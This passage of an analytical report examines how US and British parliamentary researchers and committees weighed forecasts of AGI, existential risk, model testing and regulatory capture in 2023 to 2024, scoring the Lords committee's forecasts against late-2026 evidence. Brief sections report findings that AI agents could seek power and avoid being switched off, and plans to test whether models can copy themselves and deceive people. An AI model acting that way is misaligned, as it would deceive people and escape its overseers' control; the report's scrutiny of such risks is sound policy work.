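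The historical background also gave readers a reason for patience. Harris described "summers and winters" in AI research, in which rapid progress gave way to lulls, partly because problems turned out to be harder than researchers had expected. This account is accurate and a useful corrective to Russell's story about Rutherford, but it is no better than that story as a guide to timing. Past winters show that optimists have been wrong about AI before, but they are weak evidence about whether optimists were wrong in 2023.

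Harris did pass on one of the gravest warnings. The overview's national security section says that AI systems pose security challenges for which the United States is unprepared, including "the design of advanced biological weapons". A footnote cites March 2023 Senate testimony by Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND. Amodei had cited the same testimony to support his own concerns. A member of Congress who read the overview would therefore have learned about the danger that worried Amodei most, but not that anyone expected it to become serious within two to three years.

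Harris covered company leaders' views on regulation more fully than their views on technology. Harris reported that industry had called for rules, that some analysts thought these calls served the companies' own interests, and that seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July. This account of the politics was balanced and gave members reasons to be wary of the companies, but it did not tell them what the companies had predicted.

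In its overview, CRS described what AI could already do and left out the disputed forecasts. It omitted Marcus's figure of 50 years and Russell's doubts about computing power as well as the executives' claims, so it did not favour one side's witnesses. But a member who read only this overview would likely have seen AI as a set of fast-spreading tools with familiar problems, such as bias, invented facts and lost jobs, and would not have learned that leading researchers thought human-level AI possible within five years. The overview states that it does not cover every application of AI, but it contains no similar warning about forecasts.

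CRS has good excuses for most of these omissions. Amodei and Bengio testified so close to publication that Harris may have had no time to use their evidence. Altman had given no date in May. Musk's forecast was hearsay, and printing it in a nonpartisan report might have given it more authority than it deserved. CRS may also have discussed forecasts with individual members in confidence. Hinton's omission is harder to excuse, because the *New York Times* had reported his change of mind on 1 May and he had just left Google. One sentence could have given his estimate of 5 to 20 years next to Marcus's 50.

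The way CRS divides its work may also have contributed. For more on generative AI, Harris referred readers to her short CRS paper, *Generative Artificial Intelligence: Overview, Issues, and Questions for Congress*, and GAO published a short paper on the same subject that year. She also cited her broader CRS report on issues such as the workforce, international competition, technical standards and ethics, and colleagues' papers on single areas, including consumer lending, military technology and copyright law. Papers on single areas suit a legislature whose committees each cover a particular area, but a forecast that AI will match people at most kinds of work does not fit within any one committee's area.

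### The AI Insight Forums

Senators also heard from AI developers at the AI Insight Forums, a series of closed meetings that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, held between September and December 2023. Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, attended the first. The invited speakers could talk to senators directly, without a research service first checking their claims or comparing them with other evidence.

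Some of the written contributions are public. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) addressed a 6 December forum called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" and said that his remarks drew partly on his July testimony. But a prepared statement does not show which claims senators doubted or how the speaker answered them. The transcript of the May hearing, by contrast, shows that Altman avoided giving a date and that Marcus guessed at one. If an executive gave senators a date for AGI in private, a CRS analyst would have had no public transcript to check.

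## British briefings and the Commons science committee, 2023 to 2024

In the second half of 2023, research staff at the British Parliament published several briefings on AI, while the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was partway through an inquiry into AI governance. The staff could not take sides, but the committee sometimes said which witnesses it believed.

### AGI in the research briefings

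On 14 December 2023, POST published POSTbrief 57, *Artificial intelligence*, an explainer of about 40 pages by Devyani Gajjar, its physical sciences and digital adviser. Gajjar called AGI a "theoretical form of AI". The glossary lists AGI separately from general-purpose AI, which avoids the confusion that the CRS overview of August 2023 could have caused. On timing, Gajjar wrote only that experts have "varying opinions on if, how and when" AGI and superintelligence are achievable.

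That sentence appears in a chapter on perceptions of AI, after the results of public opinion surveys. Gajjar mentioned the dispute over Microsoft's claims for GPT-4, which Russell had also described to US senators, and wrote that some experts think human intelligence and current AI are too different to compare. The passage reports a range of opinion but gives no dates, so a member could not tell how far apart the experts' predictions were. It also does not estimate how many experts hold each view.

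POST did publish other forecasts about AI. The same explainer includes an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. It also includes a 2021 estimate by another consultancy, PwC, that 7% of existing British jobs could face a high probability of automation within five years, and just under 30% after 20 years. PwC's estimate predated ChatGPT and was not obviously sounder than a forecast of AGI. Gajjar also cited a 2016 survey of expert opinion on future progress in AI, but used it to define superintelligence and did not report when the experts expected superintelligence to arrive.

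The explainer gives more information about computing power. Gajjar cited a finding that a leading model of 2020 used 600,000 times as much computing power as a notable model of 2012. That is about fivefold growth a year, which is within the range implied by the figures for chips that Amodei gave the US Senate. Gajjar also reported that this growth might not be feasible beyond 2030, because of cost, scarce chips and the difficulty of managing so many processors. The explainer does not cover what anyone expected the extra computing power to achieve.

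Gajjar includes existential risk in a bulleted list of possible harms, between false information and data security. She defines it in a footnote as "risks that could lead to human extinction or civilisational collapse", but does not say how likely anyone thinks it is. Her sources for the list include the Commons committee's interim report and briefings from the libraries of both Houses. A member who read the same warning in several parliamentary papers could easily have mistaken it for several independent findings.

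Nine named outsiders reviewed the draft, along with members of POST's board. Five were academics, two of them also affiliated with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. The others were two reviewers from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, one from the British Computing Society and one from the Government Office for Science. Nobody on the list of contributors came from a company building the most advanced models. This protected the explainer from the industry's interests, but it probably meant that no reviewer had seen an unreleased model.

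POST left most policy questions to a shorter paper, UK Parliament's *Policy implications of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), dated 9 January. POST began its key points by stating that AI "is developing at a rapid pace", and went on to list implications for matters such as privacy, liability, labour rights and disinformation.

The House of Lords Library had covered similar topics in July 2023, in a briefing by James Tobin. Tobin wrote that policymakers and AI developers alike believed the technology could change almost every area of life. He attributed this belief to a very large group and did not show whether the developers' belief deserved extra weight. The briefing then covered AI's contribution to the economy, its benefits and risks, its effects on jobs and the creative industries, and calls for rapid changes in regulation.

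A Commons Library paper on employment law followed in August. Mondaq's summary, *House of Commons Library publishes paper on AI and employment law*, states that general AI "appears to still be some way off", but does not make clear whether that judgment is the Library's or the summariser's.

### The interim report's twelve challenges

The Commons committee opened its inquiry on 20 October 2022. According to the UK Parliament page on the inquiry, written evidence was due by 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The committee accepted some later submissions and questioned 24 witnesses between January and May 2023. Google and Microsoft sent witnesses and DeepMind sent written evidence, but OpenAI and Anthropic did neither. Members therefore took OpenAI's views from its publications, press interviews and Altman's testimony in Washington.

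The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its first findings on 31 August 2023 in *The governance of artificial intelligence*. The introduction opens with a paragraph that ChatGPT wrote when asked to introduce a select committee report on AI. The members thought the paragraph captured some key themes but showed that AI was "not yet a perfect substitute" for existing ways of working. This was a small direct test, like CRS's trial of bill summaries.

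The report sets out twelve challenges for anyone governing AI:

1. Bias: AI can introduce or continue biases that society finds unacceptable.
2. Privacy: AI can identify people and use their data in ways the public does not want.
3. Misrepresentation: people can use AI to fake someone's behaviour, opinions or character.
4. Access to data: few organisations hold the datasets that the most powerful AI needs.
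5. Access to compute: few organisations can afford the computing power.
6. Black box: some models cannot explain why they produce a particular result.
7. Open source: publishing code may help innovation, but keeping it private may make harm easier to regulate.
8. Copyright: some models use other people's work.
9. Liability: the law must settle whether developers or providers answer for harm that others do with AI.
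10. Employment: AI will disrupt jobs.
11. International coordination: countries need to work together on rules.
12. Existential risk: some people think AI is a major threat to human life.

The committee relied mainly on academics and officials to judge what AI could already do. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, said in January 2023 that AI was "very far from human-level intelligence". He also called prediction "a mug's game" and said that the technology had repeatedly far exceeded what researchers reasonably expected. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, agreed that even people close to the field had been surprised. Their evidence supports a low estimate of AI's abilities in early 2023, but also suggests that such estimates could soon be out of date.

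Hugh Milward of Microsoft told members that AI had made "a new industrial revolution" possible, shortly after the company announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Vallance, who did not have that financial interest, made the same comparison, which makes it more credible, although it gives no timescale.

The committee's conclusion was firmer than this evidence. Members wrote that AI should not be seen as magic, or as something that creates "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". They called it "akin to other technologies", because people instruct it and use what it produces. This was a fair description of how most people used chatbots in 2023. But whether a machine is sentient is a separate question from whether it can improve itself or act without instructions, and the evidence the committee quoted on AI's abilities settled neither. Osborne's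 warning about surprises was also a reason to limit the conclusion to AI as it stood at the time.

### Who supported and doubted the existential warning

The most alarming statements in the existential section came from two people who worked with the government. Ian Hogarth, an investor who chaired its new AI taskforce, had written in the *Financial Times* that "God-like AI" could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Matt Clifford, a government adviser, had told an interviewer that the models expected in two years could "kill many humans, not all humans". The committee introduced Clifford's remark as a warning that the prospect Hogarth described would soon be realistic, but Clifford had predicted something less extreme, and Hogarth had given no date.

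In this section, the committee quoted two witnesses who appeared in person. Osborne believed predictions of existential harm could come true, and suggested the international rules on nuclear weapons as a model for reducing the risk. His co-researcher Michael Cohen asked members to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would actually kill everyone. He said no country would race to reach it if every country understood what it did. This argument explains why countries might cooperate if they agreed about the danger, but it is not evidence that the danger exists. In written evidence, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and Richard Moulange, a Cambridge researcher, described narrower threats, such as new biological weapons and the undermining of nuclear deterrence.

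The committee took the doubts from documents and the press. In a policy paper of March 2023, the government had called existential risks from AGI "high impact but low probability", which is hard to reconcile with what Hogarth and Clifford were saying. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, complained that talk of AGI left no room for rational discussion of other outcomes. Her objection is about attention, and would have some force even if the risk were real. Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at *MIT Technology Review*, offered only a quip, that something that sounds like bad science fiction may be just that. No sceptic had to defend a low estimate in front of the members, so the committee had little basis for deciding between the two sides.

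The committee asked the government to address all twelve challenges, without ranking them, and wrote that there was "little consensus about how AI will evolve". Members still wanted a bill in the next session of Parliament, because they thought that missing it would delay any new law until late 2025. They wrote that company leaders' calls for regulation "cannot responsibly be ignored", but also raised the possibility of regulatory capture. This is a sensible way to treat policy advice from witnesses with a stake in the outcome. The committee had no such testimony to discount on the date of AGI, because it had not questioned any of the executives whose forecasts members might have read about.

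### Testing what nobody can explain

The government replied on 16 November 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. It said it would rather learn about the models' capabilities and risks than rush to legislate. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final findings in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) on 28 May 2024, shortly before a general election. By then it had heard 33 witnesses. It kept the twelve challenges in the same order and proposed a response to each.

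The biggest change was in the sixth challenge. Witnesses in 2023 had disagreed about whether AI could be made explainable. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, called it "a counsel of despair" to suppose that future models would inevitably be black boxes, and wanted society to demand more openness. Medical researchers in Birmingham replied that other parts of medicine are also hard to explain, and that explanation should not be an absolute requirement for something proven safe and effective.

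In 2024 the committee took a position closer to the Birmingham view. It accepted that the workings of some models "are and will remain unexplainable" and told regulators to give priority to testing the models' outputs, while still trying to find out how the models produced them. Members cited an international scientific report, prepared for a summit in Seoul the same month, which found that researchers could not give understandable accounts of how general-purpose models arrive at their answers. They also quoted the Lords committee that had been investigating language models during the same period. They titled their press release *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

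The committee's section on bias gives the example of the Metropolitan Police, which had commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test its facial recognition software. Testers can give such software photographs of people whose identities they know and count its mistakes, without understanding how it compares two faces. The same approach works for a model that reads scans or summarises bills. It is less reassuring for rare and dangerous behaviour, because a model may pass a thousand tests and still fail in a situation that nobody thought to include.

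### Access to unreleased models

Outsiders need access to a model to test it. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, nine leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing models before release. The UK's new AI Safety Institute was to do the testing. Emran Mian, a senior official, told the committee that the companies' own tests were welcome, but that relying on them alone would let firms under commercial pressure mark "their own homework".

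It was unclear whether the companies had kept the agreement. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, did not tell the Commons which models the institute would test before release. In May the institute published results for five models, all of which were already public.

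Members said they were concerned, while adding that the reports might not be true. They asked the government to state:

- which models the institute had tested before release, how, and with what results;
- whether developers had made changes afterwards, or had declined to make changes the institute asked for;
- which models the institute could not get, and why.

If any developer had refused access, they wanted the government to name it and publish its reasons.

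In 2023 the committee had presented both Hogarth's fears and Pineau's impatience with them, but neither view came with a test that members could examine. If a company tells a committee that its next model cannot help anyone make a weapon, members can consider the speaker's honesty and financial interests, as US senators did with Altman, but an honest executive may still be wrong. If independent testers have the model, members can ask them what it did. It then matters who gets access, who chooses the tests and who sees the results, which is why the committee's requests were about access and disclosure.

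The institute was in a weak position to insist. It was not a regulator, did not declare models safe, and took no responsibility for decisions to release them, so publicity was the main pressure on a company that refused. The institute had recruited staff who had worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. They knew how to test such models, but Parliament would have to trust them to judge their former employers fairly.

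Testing also cannot settle a forecast about a model that nobody has built. It might give a government only a few months' warning of a dangerous ability, while a law takes years to pass. But repeating the same tests on each new model would show how quickly abilities were changing, so Parliament would no longer have to rely on companies' accounts of the trend. In a related proposal in its chapter on legislation, the committee asked the government to say which measurements, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it, would trigger a decision to legislate. It also wanted quarterly reviews so that Parliament would know whether AI had reached those thresholds. Ministers could have agreed to this just as easily whether or not they expected AGI soon.

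### Existential risk and the government's own papers

In 2024, the committee wrote that the government's assessment of existential risk as "high impact but low probability" appeared to be accurate. It wanted regulators to concentrate on present harms, and it wanted the national security agencies, supported by the institute, to watch for existential ones.

The evidence quoted in that section does not support "low probability". The scientific report for the Seoul summit found no consensus among experts on how likely the worst outcomes were or when they might occur. The committee also quoted the report's finding that, in some cases, AI agents could tend to seek power and avoid being switched off. The institute planned to test whether AI systems could copy themselves, deceive people and create more powerful models. In 2023, the committee had said that people should not attribute similar abilities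 to AI. None of this makes catastrophe likely, but someone who read only this evidence would conclude that the probability was unknown.

The government's phrase also predated its most detailed work on the subject. In October 2023, before the Bletchley summit, it published several papers on "frontier AI", its term for the most capable general-purpose models. For one of them, the Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts and set out scenarios to 2030. The committee listed this paper in a footnote on the summit, but made more use of a discussion paper from the technology department, which described two ways people could lose control of AI. They could hand over important decisions and struggle to take them back, or AI systems could actively seek more influence. The discussion paper helped members explain the risk, but they did not use the papers to say when it might arise.

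POST relied on the October papers more heavily. Gajjar cited the Government Office for Science about ten times, and one of that office's staff reviewed the explainer. Gajjar took from the office part of the definition of AGI, warnings about the supply of chips, and a prediction that a few rich companies would keep building the leading models, with Amazon and Apple possibly joining them within 18 months. The explainer leaves out the scenarios to 2030, though they would have suited POST's rules well, because an author can describe several possible futures, with dates, without saying which one to expect.

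## The Lords inquiry into large language models: witnesses and capability forecasts

The Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, chose a narrower subject than the Commons committee and was more willing to make forecasts about it. It opened an inquiry into large language models on 7 July 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*, and published its findings in *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024. The report begins with a chapter on what the models would be able to do, and it also gives likelihoods for catastrophe and human extinction.

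### The design of the inquiry

The committee asked how language models would develop over the next three years and what Britain should do in that time. With such a short horizon, members could avoid the argument over what AGI means, and later readers could judge the answers in early 2027. The horizon was less suited to assessing worries like Bengio's that human-level AI might arrive in five years.

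In its call for evidence, the committee also asked what could improve confidence in such forecasts, given their "inherent uncertainty". The Royal Statistical Society, a professional body for statisticians, answered in its *RSS Evidence for Communications and Digital Lords Select Committee Inquiry* (2023) that evaluating AI systems well would give a much better understanding of where they were heading. It wanted the government to set up a centre for the work. The committee's chapter on trends cites the society on small models and on AI's tendency to invent facts, but not on this.

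The deadline for written evidence was 5 September 2023, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* web page. The committee held its first hearing a week later and its last on 28 November. In that time 13 members, with three staff, questioned 41 witnesses and gathered more than 900 pages of written evidence. In December they met small businesses at the London offices of Intuit, a software company, and visited Google and University College London. Google's health team gave talks and demonstrated language model tools. A demonstration is direct evidence that a tool can do something, but it reveals little about how often the tool fails because the company chooses what to show.

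Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, was the committee's specialist adviser and mainly gave technical advice. Such an adviser partly makes up for members' lack of training because he can tell them when a witness has said something odd. The published evidence does not show when he did so.

### Who the witnesses were

The totals below count each witness once, by the post listed in the report's appendix. "Developers" are organisations that build or distribute AI models. Academics include two people from the Alan Turing Institute and one professor who also chaired a software company.

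| Type of witness | Number | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 9 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Cohere, Stability AI, Aleph Alpha, Hugging Face, Mozilla.ai |
| Other business | 10 | Users of AI, security and audit firms, an investor, a law firm, publishers, trade bodies |
| Academics | 10 | Five in computing or engineering, three in law or policy, two from the Turing Institute |
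| Officials | 9 | A minister and two of his staff, the chief scientific adviser, the taskforce chair, four regulators |
| Civil society and other bodies | 3 | The Ada Lovelace Institute, a US think tank, an innovation centre |

Nineteen of the 41 witnesses came from business, and civil society had very little time in front of the members. But the companies whose leaders had talked most about AGI in Washington were missing from the hearings. OpenAI sent only written evidence, and Anthropic is not on the witness list. Four of the nine developer witnesses worked on policy or privacy and did not build models. The committee therefore heard a lot about what companies wanted from regulation, but less from people who knew what the next models could do.

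### Computing power, cost and data

At the first hearing, Lord Hall asked four witnesses to separate hype from reality over the next three years. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce chair, thought the technology was underhyped. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he said the computing power given to a single model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade. He thought growth might now slow a little but would remain exponential because there was so much money to be made. Investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had risen from $20 million to $20 billion over the same decade.

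Hogarth then told members to assume "as much as a six orders of magnitude increase" in computing power within the next decade. That is a factor of a million, or about fourfold growth a year, while his figure for the previous decade implies just over sixfold a year. Over the three years the inquiry covered, the forecast implies a roughly 60-fold increase.

The committee's report includes the million-fold forecast and Hogarth's prediction of "breath-taking capabilities". It omits his remark that growth might slow and his condition, "if the last decade is anything to go by". For past growth, it replaces his factor of 100 million with 55 million, from a paper by the technology department. Both figures come to about sixfold a year, so the difference hardly matters. But a reader who saw "six orders of magnitude" without the arithmetic could easily have thought Hogarth expected growth to speed up.

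Hogarth also said that OpenAI had trained the only model on the scale of GPT-4, and that there would probably be ten such models by the middle of 2024. Members could have checked this forecast within months, which would have been a useful early test of his judgment, but the chapter on trends leaves it out.

The committee relied on Epoch, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, for evidence on money and data. Epoch estimated in its written evidence that developing a leading model would cost between $600 million and $3 billion over the next three years, possibly with substantial infrastructure costs on top. Ben Brooks, the head of public policy at Stability AI, told the committee that GPT-4 had cost something like $100 million. By that figure, Epoch was forecasting a six- to thirtyfold increase.

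Epoch also expected developers to use up the good public text, such as books, news and scientific articles, within three years. They would then have to turn to worse text or new techniques. Zoubin Ghahramani, vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, described one such technique, training models on text that other models have written, and warned that it could degrade the information people rely on. His warning deserves more weight than a promise of success would, because his own field was working on the method.

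### Open models, sudden leaps and AI that builds AI

Anyone can download and adapt an open model, while the developer of a closed model keeps control of it. The committee expected open models to multiply, but thought them unlikely to outclass the best closed models within three years "if judged on a suite of benchmarks". It cited the Royal Academy of Engineering, Stability AI and two articles in the technical press. Stability AI makes open models, so it had no reason to exaggerate their weakness. Brooks had told members that closed systems would go on "pushing the edge of the envelope". The evidence that closed models were already ahead was thinner. A footnote in the next chapter supports this claim with a discussion on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website.

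The committee saw a "realistic possibility" of unexpected, game-changing leaps in AI's ability to solve real-world problems. It reasoned that improvements in inputs, such as computing power, do not predict improvements in problem-solving. It cited a paper by the Government Office for Science and two posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety, for this claim. The phrase "realistic possibility" resembles the language intelligence analysts use for probabilities, but the committee attached no number to it in the chapter.

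This reason weakens Hogarth's forecast, which appears two pages earlier. If nobody can predict abilities from computing power, a million times more of it might bring breathtaking results or disappointing ones. The members may have believed, reasonably, that more computing power would improve the models in general but that nobody could predict which abilities would improve. They did not explain this, though, and Amodei had told the US Senate nearly the opposite, that progress was smooth enough to extrapolate.

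The committee cited no witness for its forecast that "some automation of model development may occur". The footnote lists a 2023 paper on language models doing scientific research, Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing superintelligence*, and a blog post by Tom Davidson. The committee noted that using AI to build AI could speed up parts of the work considerably, but with fewer people involved.

The committee relied more on company evidence for its less dramatic forecasts. It thought improvements in memory, error correction, the handling of complex tasks and similar weak areas were "highly likely" within three years, citing Google, the Turing Institute and several research papers. It used OpenAI's announcement of plug-ins for ChatGPT to support a forecast that models would gain more access to the internet. It cited two learned societies and a trade website for the prediction that small models,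 some running on a smartphone, would become attractive alternatives. Brooks, whose company sold to the market this prediction concerned, had made the same prediction at the first hearing and complained that talk of an "arms race" in computing overlooked it.

### How the forecasts turned out

The three years end in February 2027, so readers can now judge most of these forecasts. Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how its progress looks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed the computing used in training. A company post of September 2026 used the models' own ratings to estimate how much of Anthropic's research they were leading.

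Other evidence comes from outside the companies. METR, a group that tests AI models, published two studies in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* measured the length of the tasks that models can complete, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* analysed figures released by OpenAI. Epoch AI studied hacking in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and research ability in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Fortune reported on spending in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), and The Rundown AI compared an open model with a closed one in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026).

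| Forecast in the Lords report | What it rested on | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a million times more computing power in a decade | An official (Hogarth) | Open until 2033. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, and that better algorithms had driven most recent progress. |
| Leading models cost $600 million to $3 billion | Independent research (Epoch) | Unconfirmed. Fortune reported about $895 billion in future commitments by Anthropic, mostly for computing and infrastructure, but not the cost of a single model. |
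| Good public text runs out | Independent research (Epoch) | Unclear, but progress has continued. METR calculated that OpenAI's models had improved at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. |
| Open models multiply but trail the best closed ones | A learned society, a company, technical press | Correct so far. The Rundown AI reported that Amazon's open model, Ergo, passed 65% of tasks on a coding test, against 85% for Claude Opus 5.5. |
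| Models improve at complex tasks | A company, a research institute, papers | Correct. METR found that the longest task models complete half the time rose from about one hour of skilled work in March 2025 to as much as 27. |
| Unexpected leaps are a "realistic possibility" | An official paper, forum posts | At least one occurred. Epoch AI found Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws. |
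| Some automation of model development | A paper, a 2019 report, a blog post | Correct. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. |

The committee's record is good, partly because several of the forecasts were so vague that they could hardly have been wrong. "Some automation" would have been correct whether AI did 1% of the work or half of it, so a minister who read the phrase in 2024 could not tell which to prepare for. The amount is still disputed. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and the better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain. This suggests that models can lead a quarter of a company's research, by their own ratings, and still be some way from replacing its researchers.

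The forecast about open models was more useful because it specified what would be compared, how, and by when. Epoch's forecasts were also precise, but outsiders cannot easily check them. Developers seldom publish what a single model cost, and the OpenAI figures that METR analysed measure how well models predict OpenAI's own code, so they do not show whether anyone ran short of good public text.

The type of source was a poor guide to which forecasts mattered. A legislator who trusted only official papers and company evidence would have ignored the forecast about automation in Davidson's blog post. The post deserved attention for its argument, and the forecast mattered because AI that speeds up its own development could make every later capability arrive sooner.

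### Warnings of regulatory capture

The Lords committee wrote more than the Commons committee did about who might benefit from claims about AI. It described two ways regulatory capture could happen. Companies could lobby for rules that suit them, or officials without technical knowledge could come to rely on a small group of industry experts and share their outlook. Either could produce rules that keep new competitors out.

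At the first hearing, Neil Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge, said he saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". He recalled that open-source software had once allowed Google to compete with Microsoft, and said that big technology companies now wanted closed systems "because they do not want to be disrupted". But he also thought the security arguments against open models were serious.

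Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, made the charge more bluntly in written evidence, warning against letting large AI businesses set up a "government-protected cartel" on the strength of "speculative claims of AI risk". The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, feared that dominant companies would distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks". The committee took this from an article by one of the institute's staff, as the institute did not submit evidence.

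Some of these critics also had interests. A firm that invests in technology start-ups benefits if they are not regulated. Stability AI, whose witness also warned about market power, sold services built on open models. A campaign against monopoly has an interest in promoting its cause, though not a commercial one. Lawrence had the least obvious interest and said he was speaking independently, but his professorship was named after DeepMind. He had also served on the AI Council, an advisory body that the government disbanded in July 2023 as it built up Hogarth's taskforce.

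The companies on the other side had interests too. Microsoft and Google said they supported open technology but wanted more guardrails on powerful open models. Those guardrails would mostly burden their rivals. Hogarth pointed out that giving a model away can also be a business strategy, because a company can weaken a competitor by releasing for free what the competitor sells, and earn its money from another product. He cited Google's release of its Android phone software as a way of catching up with Apple.

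In its chapter on risk, the committee noted that some organisations "may have interests in emphasising or downplaying risk". This is more balanced than the warnings it had quoted, which were nearly all about exaggeration. But the footnote cites only a *Guardian* article on how talk of apocalyptic risk helps business, and gives no example of anyone playing risk down. The committee could have cited Andreessen Horowitz, which described the risks as speculative. That description may have been right, but it suited the firm's interests as much as warnings of danger suited those of the companies it criticised.

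The committee concluded that the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing". Its evidence mostly showed that companies had opportunities to influence regulation: officials needed industry expertise, companies were forming new lobbying groups, and technology firms were reportedly paying the salaries of US congressional staff who worked on AI. The committee did not identify a British rule that a company had already shaped to its advantage. Its proposals were modest, in keeping with this evidence. It wanted the technology department and regulators to measure how new policies would affect competition, have people argue against draft decisions, train officials and publish proposed technical standards for consultation.

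The committee also adopted part of a proposal from Stability AI. Brooks had asked the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". The committee recommended making market competition an explicit policy objective, which would help any competitor. It added that this did not mean favouring open models over closed ones, a preference that would mainly help companies like Stability AI.

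Nathan Benaich, a witness who runs an AI investment firm, wrote in Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain* that the committee had called on the government to reject "the safety panic" and regulatory capture. The committee did think that ministers had moved too far towards a narrow view of safety, but it also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, which he left out of his one-sentence summary.

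### Conflicts of interest

Hogarth was the committee's main example of a conflict of interest. He and his investment platform had put money into companies that his taskforce would deal with. He told members that he and the department's most senior official had gone through all his investments, and that he was selling shares in valuable companies to take an unpaid job. He called this "reasonably expensive". The sales reduced any financial reason he had to exaggerate AI's progress, though the chair of a new taskforce also needs Parliament to think its subject is urgent.

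The committee found no suggestion of a link between his investments, his appointment and later changes in policy. But it criticised the department for disclosing too little about what he was doing to remove his conflicts of interest, and for setting no deadline to confirm that he had finished. It recommended a public statement within six months of any such appointment.

The committee also had conflicts of interest to declare. Wooldridge was director of foundational AI research at the Turing Institute, which sent two witnesses and written evidence, and he sat on the scientific advisory board of Mind Foundry, a company that also made a submission. He agreed not to disclose information about the inquiry or try to influence policy on its main topics while it lasted. Lord Kamall was an unpaid adviser to the Startup Coalition, which also submitted written evidence. These links show how hard it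 would have been to find people who understood the subject and had no connection to it, though they do not show that anyone distorted the findings.

The government accepted the forecasts more readily than the criticism. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government Response* (2024), ministers agreed that language models would bring changes comparable to the invention of the internet. On regulatory capture, they replied that everyone joining the AI Safety Institute's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest, according to Computer Weekly. Such a rule can reveal who owns shares in a developer, but it doesn't address the committee's other worry, that officials with no financial stake might adopt the industry's views because they had nobody else to ask.

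In a letter of 2 May 2024, Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, welcomed the government's agreement on "the stakes, trends and overarching approach" (Stowell (2024)). In it, she again pressed ministers on market concentration and regulatory capture, as Wired-Gov reported.

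## The Lords report's verdicts on catastrophic and existential risk

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made its most explicit forecasts in a chapter on risk. It judged how likely a catastrophe was in Britain and how likely AI was to threaten human life everywhere, and gave a timeframe in years for each. These forecasts are easier to check than most because the committee footnoted nearly every step of its reasoning and the first deadline falls in February 2027.

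### The scale of harm

The committee found that other authors shared few terms for AI risk, so it borrowed a scale from the 2023 National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies that Britain could face.

| Level | Economic damage | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Millions of pounds | 1–8 | 1–17 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | 9–40 | 18–80 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41–200 | 81–400 |
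| Significant | Billions | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 |
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |

The committee called its use of the scale approximate. The register assesses malicious acts over the next two years and other risks over the next five, while the committee used the three-year period its inquiry covered. The committee did not place existential risk on the scale, and defined it as "a global threat to human life".

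For those three years, members mostly expected people to use language models to do familiar kinds of harm more cheaply, such as hacking, spreading terrorist propaganda, making child sexual abuse images and producing disinformation. They rated this harm between minor and moderate, which means at most 200 deaths. Two hundred deaths would be more than twice the 93 that terrorists caused in England and Wales in the 18 years to March 2021, according to figures the committee cited.

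The committee worded its threshold for a catastrophe in two ways. Paragraph 130 sets it at more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" damage above £10 billion. The conclusion in paragraph 140 refers to thousands of British deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage. A cyberattack that cost £15 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe under the first wording but not the second. A forecast that no catastrophe will happen is much harder to get wrong if a catastrophe requires both mass death and enormous cost.

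### What the committee concluded

The committee judged catastrophes "not likely within three years, though this cannot be ruled out". It thought this assessment could change as the abilities of the next generation of models became clearer and open models spread.

The Lords committee wrote in paragraph 154 of a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" of existential risk. In paragraph 155 it concluded that such risks were "almost certain" not to materialise within three years and "highly likely" not to within a decade. Members hoped that concern would decline as people understood the technology better. They wanted the government to monitor every eventuality without being distracted from AI's opportunities and more immediate risks.

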